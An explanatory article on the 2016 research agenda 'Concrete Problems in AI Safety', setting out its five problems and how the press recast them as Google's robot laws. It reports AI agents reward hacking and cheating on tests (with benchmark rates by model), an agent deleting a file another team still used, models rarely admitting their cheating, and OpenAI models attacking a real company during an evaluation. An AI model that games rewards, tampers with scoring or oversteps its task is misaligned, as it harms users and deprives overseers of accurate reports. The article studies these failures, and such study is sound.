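# How "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was reported as Google's new laws of robotics

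## The 2016 paper, its announcement and Asimov's Three Laws

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out open questions about accidents in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn their behaviour from data or practice. In the abstract they call these questions "five practical research problems". Several technology sites presented the paper as a set of rules. The hobbyist site DIY Drones reposted an article about it from the business magazine Fast Company as *Google creates its own laws of robotics*. ITPro's *Read Google's five rules for human-friendly AI* presented the five problems as rules that superseded the Three Laws of Robotics, the commands that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave to the robots in his stories.

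"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a research agenda that sets out questions for others to work on, and it contains no laws. Despite the headlines, much of the coverage described the problems fairly, and the lead author thought the media had mostly understood the work. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, later wrote safety rules for robots, but written rules like these leave many of the 2016 paper's questions unanswered.

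### Publication and authors

Jacob Steinhardt submitted the 29-page paper to arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 21 June 2016, and a revised version followed on 25 July. Of the six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. The other three were Steinhardt of Stanford University, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI, then a young research laboratory. Christiano did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor, partly at OpenAI, and held a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Amodei had moved to OpenAI by 31 August, when Ariel Conn (2016) published *Transcript*, an interview with him, for the same institute.

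OpenAI and Google each announced the paper on their own sites. Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), dated 21 June, and described the paper as "led by Google Brain researchers". Olah (2016) followed a day later with *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* on Google's research blog. He introduced a "technical paper" and a collaboration among scientists at four institutions. He called the five problems "long-term research questions" that were "minor issues today" but important for future systems. Neither post mentions Asimov or proposes a rule for robots to follow.

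The word "Google" in the headlines had some basis. Half the authors worked there, Google's blog carried the most visible announcement, and people close to the project also put the company first. Karnofsky (2016), in a note also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, told readers of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy that Google Research had released the paper with collaborators elsewhere. He also disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, so his warm recommendation was not neutral. The paper did not set Google policy, however. Its authors thank the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish, and they do not commit the company to any standard for its products.

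### What the authors mean by an accident

A programmer writing ordinary software spells out what the computer should do at each step. In machine learning, the programmer supplies a model that has many adjustable settings, some examples or an environment to practise in, and an objective function, which is a formula that scores how well the system is doing. A training procedure then adjusts the settings to maximise that score. In his interview with Conn's co-host Seth Baum, Amodei gave examples of what the function might measure. For a speech recogniser it might be the share of words it gets right, for an image classifier the share of pictures it puts in the correct class, and for a program that plays the board game Go the probability of winning. Anything the designer wants but leaves out of the formula has no direct influence on training.

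The authors pay particular attention to reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, tries actions and learns from the reward that follows. The usual aim is to maximise the agent's expected total reward, so an action with a poor immediate result can still be worth taking if it leads to higher rewards later. The designer chooses what earns reward and leaves the agent to find a way of earning it. Amodei pointed to robots, self-driving cars and the control of power in Google's data centres as uses of the method. He said that more can go wrong, often in quite mundane ways, once software controls physical equipment.

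"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system. This excludes harm that somebody intends, and Amodei and colleagues list "security" and "abuse" as neighbouring subjects. Security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, such as when a criminal fools a face recognition system, while abuse concerns using a system to attack others, such as when a criminal trains a program to break into websites. The authors also set aside privacy, fairness, transparency and economic policy, while noting that these topics overlap with their own.

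"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five ways a system can go wrong without anyone intending it: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift. It repeatedly uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate them, and Amodei described one of these examples as "kind of a parable". The paper's subject is much wider than robotics and includes speech recognition, medical diagnosis, ad placement and the running of power grids, which may involve no robots.

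### Why they wrote it

Amodei became interested in AI safety because systems he had worked on were brittle. A speech recogniser trained on unaccented American speakers in quiet surroundings could come close to human accuracy but perform terribly on accented or noisy speech. At Google he also saw the damage from a photo classifier that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He blamed the unintended insult on a combination of the classifier and its training data.

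He found a fair amount of earlier research on failures of this kind, but it was scattered across largely unrelated parts of the literature and often tied to one application. Much of it was also old for the field and took no account of neural networks' progress in vision, speech, language and game playing over the previous three or four years. He therefore wanted a paper that would review the existing work and set out what remained to be done. The review was broad, with a bibliography of 170 entries that extends to econometrics and the formal verification of aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

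The other influence was a debate about machines more intelligent than people. Amodei had read the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of the dangers of such machines, and found their work thought-provoking. But he thought it important that a researcher studying how machine learning goes wrong should, for the present, stay with the kinds of systems people were already building. He saw a "middle space" between the scattered technical papers and the visionary writing about the far future. Olah likewise called most of the public discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group associated with Yudkowsky, with studying several of the same issues at "a more philosophical level", and describes its own focus as the empirical study of practical problems.

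The same five problems could be "practical" in the abstract and "long-term" on Google's blog because mild forms of them already existed in 2016, and the authors expected them to grow more serious as systems took on harder tasks with less supervision. Game-playing agents, for instance, were already winning video games by exploiting glitches. The authors called small-scale accidents "a very concrete threat" and admitted that the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. Amodei went somewhat further in the interview. He thought that scenarios like Bostrom's would result if problems such as reward hacking occurred in a system more powerful than human beings.

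Amodei said he hoped that research on weak systems would teach much about powerful ones, though this was a matter of judgement. He favoured starting with weak systems because a researcher can suspect a fault in one, test for it, find that the suspicion was partly right and partly wrong, and try again, which is impossible with a machine that does not exist. OpenAI's announcement noted that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research was possible with the systems of the day. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" addresses that doubt by reviewing possible approaches to each problem and ending each discussion with a passage headed "Potential Experiments". Amodei called it "more kind of an agenda paper", which he and his colleagues intended to follow with attempts to solve the problems in real systems.

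### The Three Laws of Robotics

The rules to which journalists compared this agenda were by then more than seventy years old. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, a short story in the March issue of the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, has an engineer named Gregory Powell count them off on the fingers of his glove. In slightly shortened form they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
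2. A robot must obey the orders of human beings, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The First Law had already appeared by itself in "Liar!", a story of May 1941, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*. Asimov credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with formulating all three laws in a conversation in December 1940. Campbell thought the laws were already implicit in Asimov's early robot stories. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which comes before the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole.

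Each law is a command with a robot as its subject, and the exceptions rank the commands. Human safety comes before obedience, and obedience before the robot's survival. In Asimov's fiction, the manufacturers build this ranking into the robot's "positronic" brain. Powell explains that danger sets up a potential that turns a robot back, but a human order to go on sets up a stronger opposing one, so the robot obeys. In "Runaround", the makers have strengthened one robot's Third Law, so the balance fails.

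Asimov could take the engineering for granted. His robots leave the factory able to recognise a human being, foresee harm and weigh one law against another, although many of his plots depend on what exactly a word like "human" covers. In 2016 no one knew how to train a machine learning system to do these things reliably, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about difficulties at that level. Olah's list therefore has five questions beginning with "How", and OpenAI's has five beginning with "Can". The questions are for researchers to answer, and neither list contains rules for a robot to obey.

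The five problems are also not ranked. Olah began with negative side effects and ended with distributional shift, while OpenAI began with safe exploration and ended with scalable oversight, and the meaning stayed the same. The order of Asimov's laws does matter, because a robot that put obedience ahead of human safety would injure people if ordered to.

The two also differ in what they cover. The First Law forbids a robot to hurt a person for any reason, even if a malicious owner orders it, while the paper's definition of an accident excludes such deliberate harm. The paper also counts a broken vase as harm, which the First Law does not cover because it concerns only harm to people. Both aim to keep machines from harming people, so Asimov would have been an easy and familiar comparison for a journalist, but the resemblance does not go much further.

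### The single reference to Asimov

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions Asimov once, in a survey of related efforts near the end. Under "Other Calls for Work on Safety", after a 2015 open letter and a document on research priorities, it gives one sentence to *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)*, a 1994 paper in which Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni proposed looking for ways to formalise the First Law. Amodei and colleagues gloss the law in brackets as "robots must not harm humans", without Asimov's clause about inaction, and observe that the older work deals mainly with classical planning, a technique in which a program works out a sequence of actions from a formal description of the world. They neither endorse the proposal nor build on it, and they do not use Asimov's laws to define an accident or to discuss the five problems.

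In the conclusion, the authors grant that engineers can handle, and have handled, many present-day safety problems with "ad hoc fixes or case-by-case rules". They doubt that this will be enough for fully autonomous systems, and argue for "a unified approach" to preventing unintended harm. Their criticism concerns case-by-case rules, not Asimov's laws, which are few and very general. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Brockman gave an example of the research the authors wanted. They asked whether engineers could build a robot that moves an object without breaking anything on the way, and without "manually programming a separate penalty for each possible bad behavior".

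## The five research problems in the paper

Amodei and colleagues sort their five problems by where a design goes wrong. Negative side effects and reward hacking arise when a designer writes down the wrong objective function, so that even a system that learns perfectly from unlimited data will do harm. Scalable oversight concerns designers who have a correct measure of success, such as a person's considered opinion, but cannot practically consult it often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few checks. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but the system does damage because it is still learning how the world works or because it learned from data unlike the conditions it later meets.

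In the interview with Conn and Baum, Amodei called this a natural way for a researcher to break the subject down. The breakdown also separates faults that more data might fix from those it cannot. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature in 2016. Side effects and reward hacking had much less, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes its suggestions for them as preliminary.

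### Negative side effects

A negative side effect is damage that a system causes, while pursuing its task, to something its objective function does not include. In the paper's example, a designer rewards the cleaning robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot's reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over if that saves any effort.

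Some invented numbers show how little effort is enough. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 5 steps and goes through the vase, and the route around it takes 7. The direct route scores 5 and the detour 3, so training favours breaking the vase to save two steps. A penalty of 4 points for a broken vase reverses the result:

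| Route | Steps | Score without a penalty | Score with a 4-point vase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Around the vase | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The penalty protects only this vase. If a laptop lies on the direct route the next day, the robot scores 5 for driving over it and 3 for going around it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also mentions short-circuited sockets and damaged walls, and says a designer probably could not list every possible disruption. It suggests looking for a general solution because side effects are similar from task to task. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

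One candidate is an impact regulariser, an extra term in the objective function that penalises change to the environment. The simplest version measures the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. The robot loses points for a broken vase even though nobody mentioned vases, but it also loses points for every other change, whoever makes it. Suppose it loses 4 points for each object, other than the box, that is out of its original place, and 1 point for each step it takes. If somebody moves a chair and the robot can put it back in two steps, it gains 2 points overall by undoing what the person did.

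Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a different comparison, between how the room will turn out if the robot carries on and how it would turn out if the robot followed a passive policy, π_null, such as standing still. The robot is penalized for breaking the vase, which happens only if it acts, but not for the chair, which moves in both cases. However, "passive" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops all activity while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going. The designer could instead use a slow but safe procedure as the baseline and let the robot improve on it. The penalty would still depend on how the designer describes the room and measures the distance between its possible states. A spinning fan, for example, can count as unchanging or as constantly changing, depending on the measure.

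Another proposal is to penalise influence, so that the robot avoids positions from which it could easily do damage. It would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if its task gave it no reason to spill any. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses a quantity called empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and its possible future state. This roughly measures how precisely the agent can control what happens next, rather than how much it can change. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not press it. A penalty on empowerment could also encourage the robot to smash the vase now, because that removes the option of smashing it later.

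To test such ideas, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a toy environment in which an agent moves a block past many vases. The obstacles change at random in every episode while the goal stays the same, so the agent cannot memorise one safe path. The experiment would show whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being explicitly told to.

AI agents that operate computers now cause damage of this kind in files and software. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent whose task was to free space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints, and an automatic classifier labelled 622 of 3,607 reports (17.2%) as destructive actions. The reports are unverified and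 come from people with complaints, so they don't show how often agents do such damage.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a system scores highly on its objective function in a way that defeats the function's purpose. The job itself may go undone, whereas the robot that breaks the vase still delivers the box. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. Amodei and colleagues also cite a real case in which an evolutionary search, set to produce a circuit that kept time, produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby PC.

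"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that the wrong objective functions behind these failures have general causes, which researchers can study, and are not just the result of careless design. One cause is that a robot has only an imperfect view of the world. The designer wants a clean office but can reward the robot only for what its sensors detect. If the robot covers its camera, it detects no mess even when the office is dirty.

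Another cause is Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. Normally, a cleaning robot that uses more bleach has probably done more cleaning. But if a designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it could earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Feedback loops can also make a measure unreliable. An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, until the number of clicks is a poor measure of how useful an advert is.

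"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" singles out wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward, as particularly difficult to avoid. Even an abstract reward, like the score in a board game, has to exist physically somewhere, such as in a sensor or transistors, and an agent with enough freedom to act could interfere with it. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

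Several of the proposed defences help with some hacks but not others. A cap on the total reward removes the incentive to seek rare, enormous payoffs, but a robot can still reach the cap by closing its eyes. A designer can also combine several measures of cleanliness, such as visible dirt and the occupants' opinion of the room. This makes cheating harder unless one trick satisfies all of them, as pushing the mess into a cupboard might.

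A trip wire is a weakness that the designer leaves in the system on purpose. An agent with the right objective would have no reason to exploit it, so if the agent does, the system alerts the designer and stops at once. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that trip wires only detect reward hacking or reduce the risk, and that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

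"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes an experiment based on the "delusion box", an existing test environment in which agents can distort their own perception so that they appear to receive high reward. The experiment would use richer worlds where this opportunity arises naturally, such as a physics simulation in which an agent can alter the light reaching its sensors. A successful method would keep the agent working on the external goal in many such worlds.

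Reward hacking is now the most measured of the five problems. NIST, the US standards agency, links its appearance in large language models to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning to train them for complex work such as software development. The 2025 post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that, on average, 30% of a model's solutions on the coding benchmark GSO were reward hacks. The benchmark's correctness tests caught many of these but not all.

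The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models, and the headline figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the testers repeated each variant five times and counted three kinds of behaviour: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. These categories are broader than the 2016 definition of reward hacking, so the deleted file counts as cheating here, although Amodei and colleagues would more naturally call it a side effect.

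| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon appear on Gray Swan's overview page. Faisal reports the others, along with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. With margins of that size, the order of the models near the top is uncertain, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by them. Two models from the same company, Google DeepMind, differ by more than 50 percentage points. Developers can evidently reduce the rate a great deal, though none has reached zero. An agent that cheated in 0.8% of runs would still cheat about eight times in a thousand if the scenarios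 were typical of its work.

Training can also make reward hacking worse. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small reinforcement learning test worlds, into text for language models. Each task has a reward the agent observes and a safety objective it doesn't. The models earned high observed reward but did poorly on the hidden objective from the start, and the gap widened when the researchers trained them directly on the observed reward. One would expect this from Goodhart's law, since such training optimizes harder for a faulty measure.

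Researchers have also used something close to the trip wire. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable hacks in coding and command-line tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. It is meant to measure cheating rather than to stop an agent at work, and it can miss hacks that nobody planted.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of getting the intended behaviour when the true measure of success is impractical to check often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put a stray phone aside. It could get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but Amodei told Conn and Baum that nobody would sell a robot like that. He also gave the subtler example of a concert ticket, which is valuable the day before the concert and rubbish the day after.

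The true measure might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the designer uses an easier check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The difference between the two measures allows the other problems to occur. A careful inspection would reveal a broken vase or a mess under the rug that a check for visible dirt would miss.

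Amodei and colleagues frame the task as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of its episodes, or practice runs, but researchers judge its performance on all of them. An agent that ignores the unscored episodes will usually learn very slowly. One remedy is to train a model on the scored episodes, use it to predict the reward for the rest, and give those predictions less weight because they are less certain. For this to work, the system must also learn when an easily obtained signal is a reliable guide.

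Another approach is hierarchical reinforcement learning. A top-level agent makes a few broad decisions and delegates the details to sub-agents, which it rewards frequently, so people need to evaluate only the overall result. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges in a footnote that the sub-agents may not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as that agent may not serve the human's.

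In their first, deliberately easy experiment, an agent learns a basic control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, but receives its reward on only a random 10% of episodes. The researchers then see whether it learns nearly as quickly as an agent rewarded in every episode. The next step would be Atari games, in which the agent could choose when to ask for its reward, such as when an enemy ship blows up. A harder version would let the agent change the score on the screen without changing the real score.

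Evaluators now often use one language model to check another, which takes less effort than human inspection. The UK government's AI Security Institute had an automated monitor read the full record of each test run and flag cheating, then estimated how much the monitor missed by testing it on cases that people had found by hand. The institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. Asking the model under test is easier still, but The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that the models in the institute's tests acknowledged their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Efroni notes that human inspection can be unreliable too.

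### Safe exploration

A system that learns by trial and error must sometimes take an action that does not look best, to find out what happens. Safe exploration means doing this without causing serious or irreversible harm. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

Common exploration methods ignore the danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration sometimes picks an action at random, while R-max treats anything untried as promising. A bad choice in an Atari game loses some points, but one may crash a robot helicopter beyond repair. More sophisticated exploration could do more harm, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan can get further with it than one that makes isolated random moves.

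Amodei and colleagues accept that a fixed rule works for the helicopter. Engineers can program an override that spins the propellers to gain height whenever it comes too close to the ground, whatever the learned policy recommends. This is adequate when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. An agent that runs a power grid could cause so many kinds of failure that its designers are unlikely to foresee each one and write an override for it. Amodei and colleagues would like agents to use general knowledge to avoid danger instead. For example, a person who wants to learn about tigers needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

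One approach is to let the agent explore freely within limits where any mistake is recoverable, though the designer has to know those limits in advance. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or another program has time to rescue it. Practice in a simulator avoids real damage, but no simulator reproduces every complex situation, so some exploration in the real world will probably always be necessary. Requiring human approval for risky actions raises the oversight problem again, because the agent may explore too often or too fast for a person to judge.

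"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes an experiment with a broad collection of toy environments that contain different kinds of traps. The traps should follow enough of a pattern that a clever agent can predict them, but vary enough that it can't just memorize each one.

Recent evidence on this problem is less direct. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models, after OpenAI set them a hacking challenge in pre-release testing. This happened during an evaluation rather than exploration in training, but it is a reason not to assume that what happens in a test environment will stay there. Çağatan and Zhao found that too little exploration can also leave a system unsafe. Their language models were competent enough at the outset to settle on a rewarding strategy early in training, before they had discovered safer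 alternatives.

### Distributional shift

Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. A robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals may use them in an office, where they would do a lot of harm. It might also try to wash an office pet with soap because it has never encountered a pet before. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is most concerned with systems that fail without any sign of doubt. For example, a medical classifier that is confident in a wrong diagnosis will not pass the case to a doctor, as it could if it were unsure.

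Amodei and colleagues call the distribution of the training data p₀ and the distribution of the data the system receives in use p∗. They want a system that often performs well on p∗ and can detect when it is performing badly. The designer usually has plenty of training examples labeled with correct answers, but few or no labeled examples from p∗.

One method weights each training example by p∗(x)/p₀(x), where x is the input, so that examples more common in use than in training count for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a speech recogniser's training recordings are quiet and 10% are noisy, but half of its users' recordings are noisy. Each quiet recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each noisy one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the recogniser makes errors on 5% of quiet speech and 30% of noisy speech, its average error on the training mixture is 7.5%. The weighted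 average is 17.5%, the error rate users would experience. The designer can use the same weights to retrain the system.

The method becomes unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. If only one training recording in a thousand were noisy, each noisy one would have a weight of 500, and a few unusual recordings could determine the estimate. With no noisy recordings, there would be nothing to reweight. The method also assumes that the correct answer for a given input stays the same, an assumption known as covariate shift. This would be false if the same stain needed a solvent in a factory and mild soap in an office. Without correct answers from the new setting, the designer cannot test the assumption, so the system may fail without the designer noticing.

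A less ambitious approach, unsupervised risk estimation, only tries to estimate how often a system is wrong on new data that has no answers attached. The system can get everything wrong on completely unfamiliar inputs as long as it reports a high expected error. The method still needs assumptions about how errors arise, for example that certain errors are independent. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also asks whether such techniques can handle complex situations or will only ever give very cautious predictions. Detecting the shift doesn't settle what the system should do next, because there may be no time to ask a person in an emergency.

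As an experiment, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes training a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and testing it on noisy and accented speech. Even if the recogniser transcribes this speech poorly, its confidence should match its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. It should also do no worse on the kind of speech it was trained on.

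Evaluators still have to guard against results that hold only on familiar material, and Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. Misbehaviour learned in training can also carry over to new conditions. Faisal reports research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

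## How five research questions became "laws" in the press

### An earlier comparison with Asimov

Reporters were comparing Google's safety research with Asimov's laws before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. Earlier in June 2016, researchers from DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on how people could interrupt a learning agent without it learning to prevent the interruption. Several outlets called this a "kill switch". The full headline of Player.One's *Google DeepMind AI Team Has Moved The Needle* ended "Toward Implementing The Three Laws Of Robotics". Templeton covered the same paper for the technology site ExtremeTech in *Google's developing its own version of the Laws of Robotics*.

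Both writers were more careful in the text. Player.One set out the three laws but conceded that DeepMind's paper "doesn't go that far". Templeton called the software "less a killswitch than a blind spot" because it kept the AI from learning the wrong lessons. The comparison with the three laws had some basis, since a machine that lets people stop it is obeying an order, as the Second Law requires.

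The kill switch was still recent news when Olah announced the second paper on 22 June. 9to5Google, Gizmodo, ITPro, eWeek and International Business Times all mentioned the kill switch in their reports on the five problems. They therefore presented a research agenda as the latest development in a story about Google restraining its machines, which may have made it seem natural to call the agenda "rules".

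### The headlines

9to5Google made the comparison in its headline, *Google formulates real-life version of Asimov's three laws of robotics*, and its opening paragraph credited scientists at all four institutions with "proposing the real-life equivalent for AI systems". The rest of the article was mostly Olah's text, including his five questions word for word, so anyone who read past the introduction got an accurate account of the problems.

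In Gizmodo's joking article *Google's AI Safety Rules Are Way More Boring Than Asimov's*, the writer pretended to be puzzled that the researchers had chosen a cleaning robot over "a sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us", and thought their list less elegant than Asimov's. Gizmodo used "rules" in the headline but "five problems" in the text below, each with a question beginning "how".

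PhoneArena's headline, *Google announces 5 safety rules for its artificial intelligence development*, sounds like company policy. The article referred to "long-term research questions" and suggested that these, "not unlike The Three Laws of Robotics", should provide some guidance as AI reached consumer products. It also copied Olah's list, misnaming reward hacking "Reward Thinking" but describing it correctly.

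All three sites credited CNET as well as Google, so they evidently found the news in the same place. Those credits do not show that the comparison to Asimov began with CNET, and ExtremeTech and Player.One had already used it that month.

ITPro made the strongest claim, that Google's five rules were "superseding" Asimov's. The Three Laws were a fictional device, not a standard that robot makers followed, so Google had nothing to supersede. Fast Company's article, as DIY Drones reposted it, printed the Three Laws in full and then credited Google with "if not laws, then guidelines" for robot behaviour. This wording avoided calling them laws but still implied that Google was telling robots how to behave.

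### From questions to commands

The most important change was grammatical. Olah's questions ask how engineers can get a certain result, while ITPro's rules state the result as a requirement:

| Problem | Olah's question | ITPro's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | "How can we ensure that an AI system" will not harm its surroundings as it works? | "Ensuring that an AI system" will not harm its surroundings as it works |
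| Reward hacking | "How can we avoid gaming of the reward function?" | AI must complete its task "properly without cutting corners" |
| Scalable oversight | How can a system respect aspects of the objective that are too expensive to evaluate often? | AI "should not need continuous feedback from a human programmer" |
| Safe exploration | How can we prevent "exploratory moves with very negative repercussions"? | AI "needs to avoid damaging objects in its environment" |
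| Distributional shift | How can a system recognise an unfamiliar environment and behave robustly in it? | AI should adapt to an unfamiliar environment "and still perform" |

In the first row, the two versions share almost all their words, but the press version drops "How can we", the phrase that contained the research problem. It was already clear that a robot should not break vases, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asked how to train one that wouldn't.

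ITPro's reward hacking rule is even less useful to an engineer. Training needs a score that a computer can calculate, and the word "properly" doesn't define one, so an engineer could follow the rule only if somebody had already solved reward hacking.

ITPro also got safe exploration wrong. Its version, that AI should not damage objects while performing its task, describes negative side effects again and leaves out exploration. ITPro's rule for distributional shift leaves out the need for a system to notice when it is doing badly.

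The names of the problems may have encouraged this reading. Two of Olah's headings begin with "Avoiding", and Gizmodo turned one of them into an instruction, "Avoid reward hacking". CyberCureMe's *Google researchers tackle AI and robotics safety*, a repost of ExtremeTech's article on the paper, did the same with both headings and introduced the list as "five goals designers must keep in mind". Under the first heading, it turned the question about disturbing the environment into a statement that a cleaning robot "should not create messes or damage its environment".

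ExtremeTech conveyed some of the difficulty. It pointed out that an owner could not feasibly explain every small object in a room to a robot, and that a robot sorting homework or mail on a desk might need "extensive hand-holding". It also quoted the paper's definition of an accident. Its list of commands is less misleading than ITPro's because the surrounding text explains why a robot would struggle to follow them.

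HuffPost UK's *Google's AI Research Team Outline Five Questions Every Robot Needs To Answer* made a different mistake. It kept the questions but said each robot would have to answer all five before people could deem it "a safe and responsible member of society". Olah's "we" meant researchers, who have to work out problems such as how to design reward functions. HuffPost UK did say that "these are no Asimov's laws", and it offered a sensible example of its own, a quarry robot that is free to find the best technique but should not start using explosives without asking.

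### From research problems to company rules

Olah called the five items "long-term research questions". ITPro and PhoneArena called them rules in their headlines and questions in their text, often within a few lines, so the writers had read the announcement and still chose to call them rules. ExtremeTech wrote that Google was "calling for an initial set of guidelines designed to govern AI", and PC Magazine (2016) printed the same phrase in a nearly identical article in its August issue. Google had called for research, and neither the paper nor the blog post asked anyone to draw up guidelines.

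Readers who see the five problems called "rules" can reasonably ask whether they are in force, who enforces them and what happens to a robot that breaks one. These questions have no answers, because the five are research problems. It is more useful to ask whether anyone has solved them and how one would know, but readers are less likely to ask this when the problems are called "rules".

Most outlets also presented the work of four institutions as Google's. Gizmodo wrote of "Google engineers" and Fast Company of Google Brain, without mentioning OpenAI, Stanford or Berkeley. 9to5Google, PhoneArena and ITPro named the partners in the text but only Google in the headline. This was ordinary shorthand, and specialists used it too. Krakovna (2016) announced the paper for the Future of Life Institute on 22 June under the title *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* and named the other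 institutions in her first sentence. OpenAI's own post had described the work as led by Google Brain.

Naming only Google is more misleading when the headline also contains "rules" or "laws", because the force of a rule, unlike the content of a research question, depends on who issues it. "Google announces 5 safety rules" suggests that a company is exercising authority over its own products or other people's. If the headline had named all four institutions, readers would have found it harder to imagine a body that could issue such rules.

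### From learning systems to robots, and from accidents to takeover

The abstract of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about "accidents in machine learning systems", but most of the press wrote about robots. Fast Company described guidelines for "how robots should act", and HuffPost UK thought their basic purpose was to help create the next generation of factory robots. The Verge, whose article reappeared as Tech Lighting News' *Google's AI researchers say these are the five key problems* (2017), recognised that the cleaning robot was only an example and attributed its use to "PR reasons". But it then described the paper's real subject as any AI agent that would control a robot among people, which leaves out the paper's medical classifiers, speech recognisers and other software without a body.

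Olah and his co-authors are partly responsible for the press calling their research questions "laws". Olah's post uses a cleaning robot in nearly every example, so a reporter on a short deadline would naturally describe the paper as being about robots. Asimov was an obvious reference for a story about robot safety, but would have been a less natural one for a story about a system that places adverts.

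The press's shift from accidents to a robot takeover is harder to excuse. ITPro said that AI creators should ask the five questions "to avoid the risk of a singularity in which robots rule over humankind". Most of the paper's examples are minor accidents, such as a robot breaking a vase.

Android Authority's *Google outlines some key ways to keep an AI from taking over the world* at least gave an argument. It identified the five problems as parts of what Bostrom calls the "control problem", the difficulty of controlling a sufficiently intelligent artificial mind. It said that avoiding negative side effects covered everything from a knocked-over vase to an AI turning the solar system into a computer to calculate the digits of pi. It described the blog's examples as deliberately harmless, and said that researchers must address each problem before it would be safe to go ahead with general-purpose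 AI.

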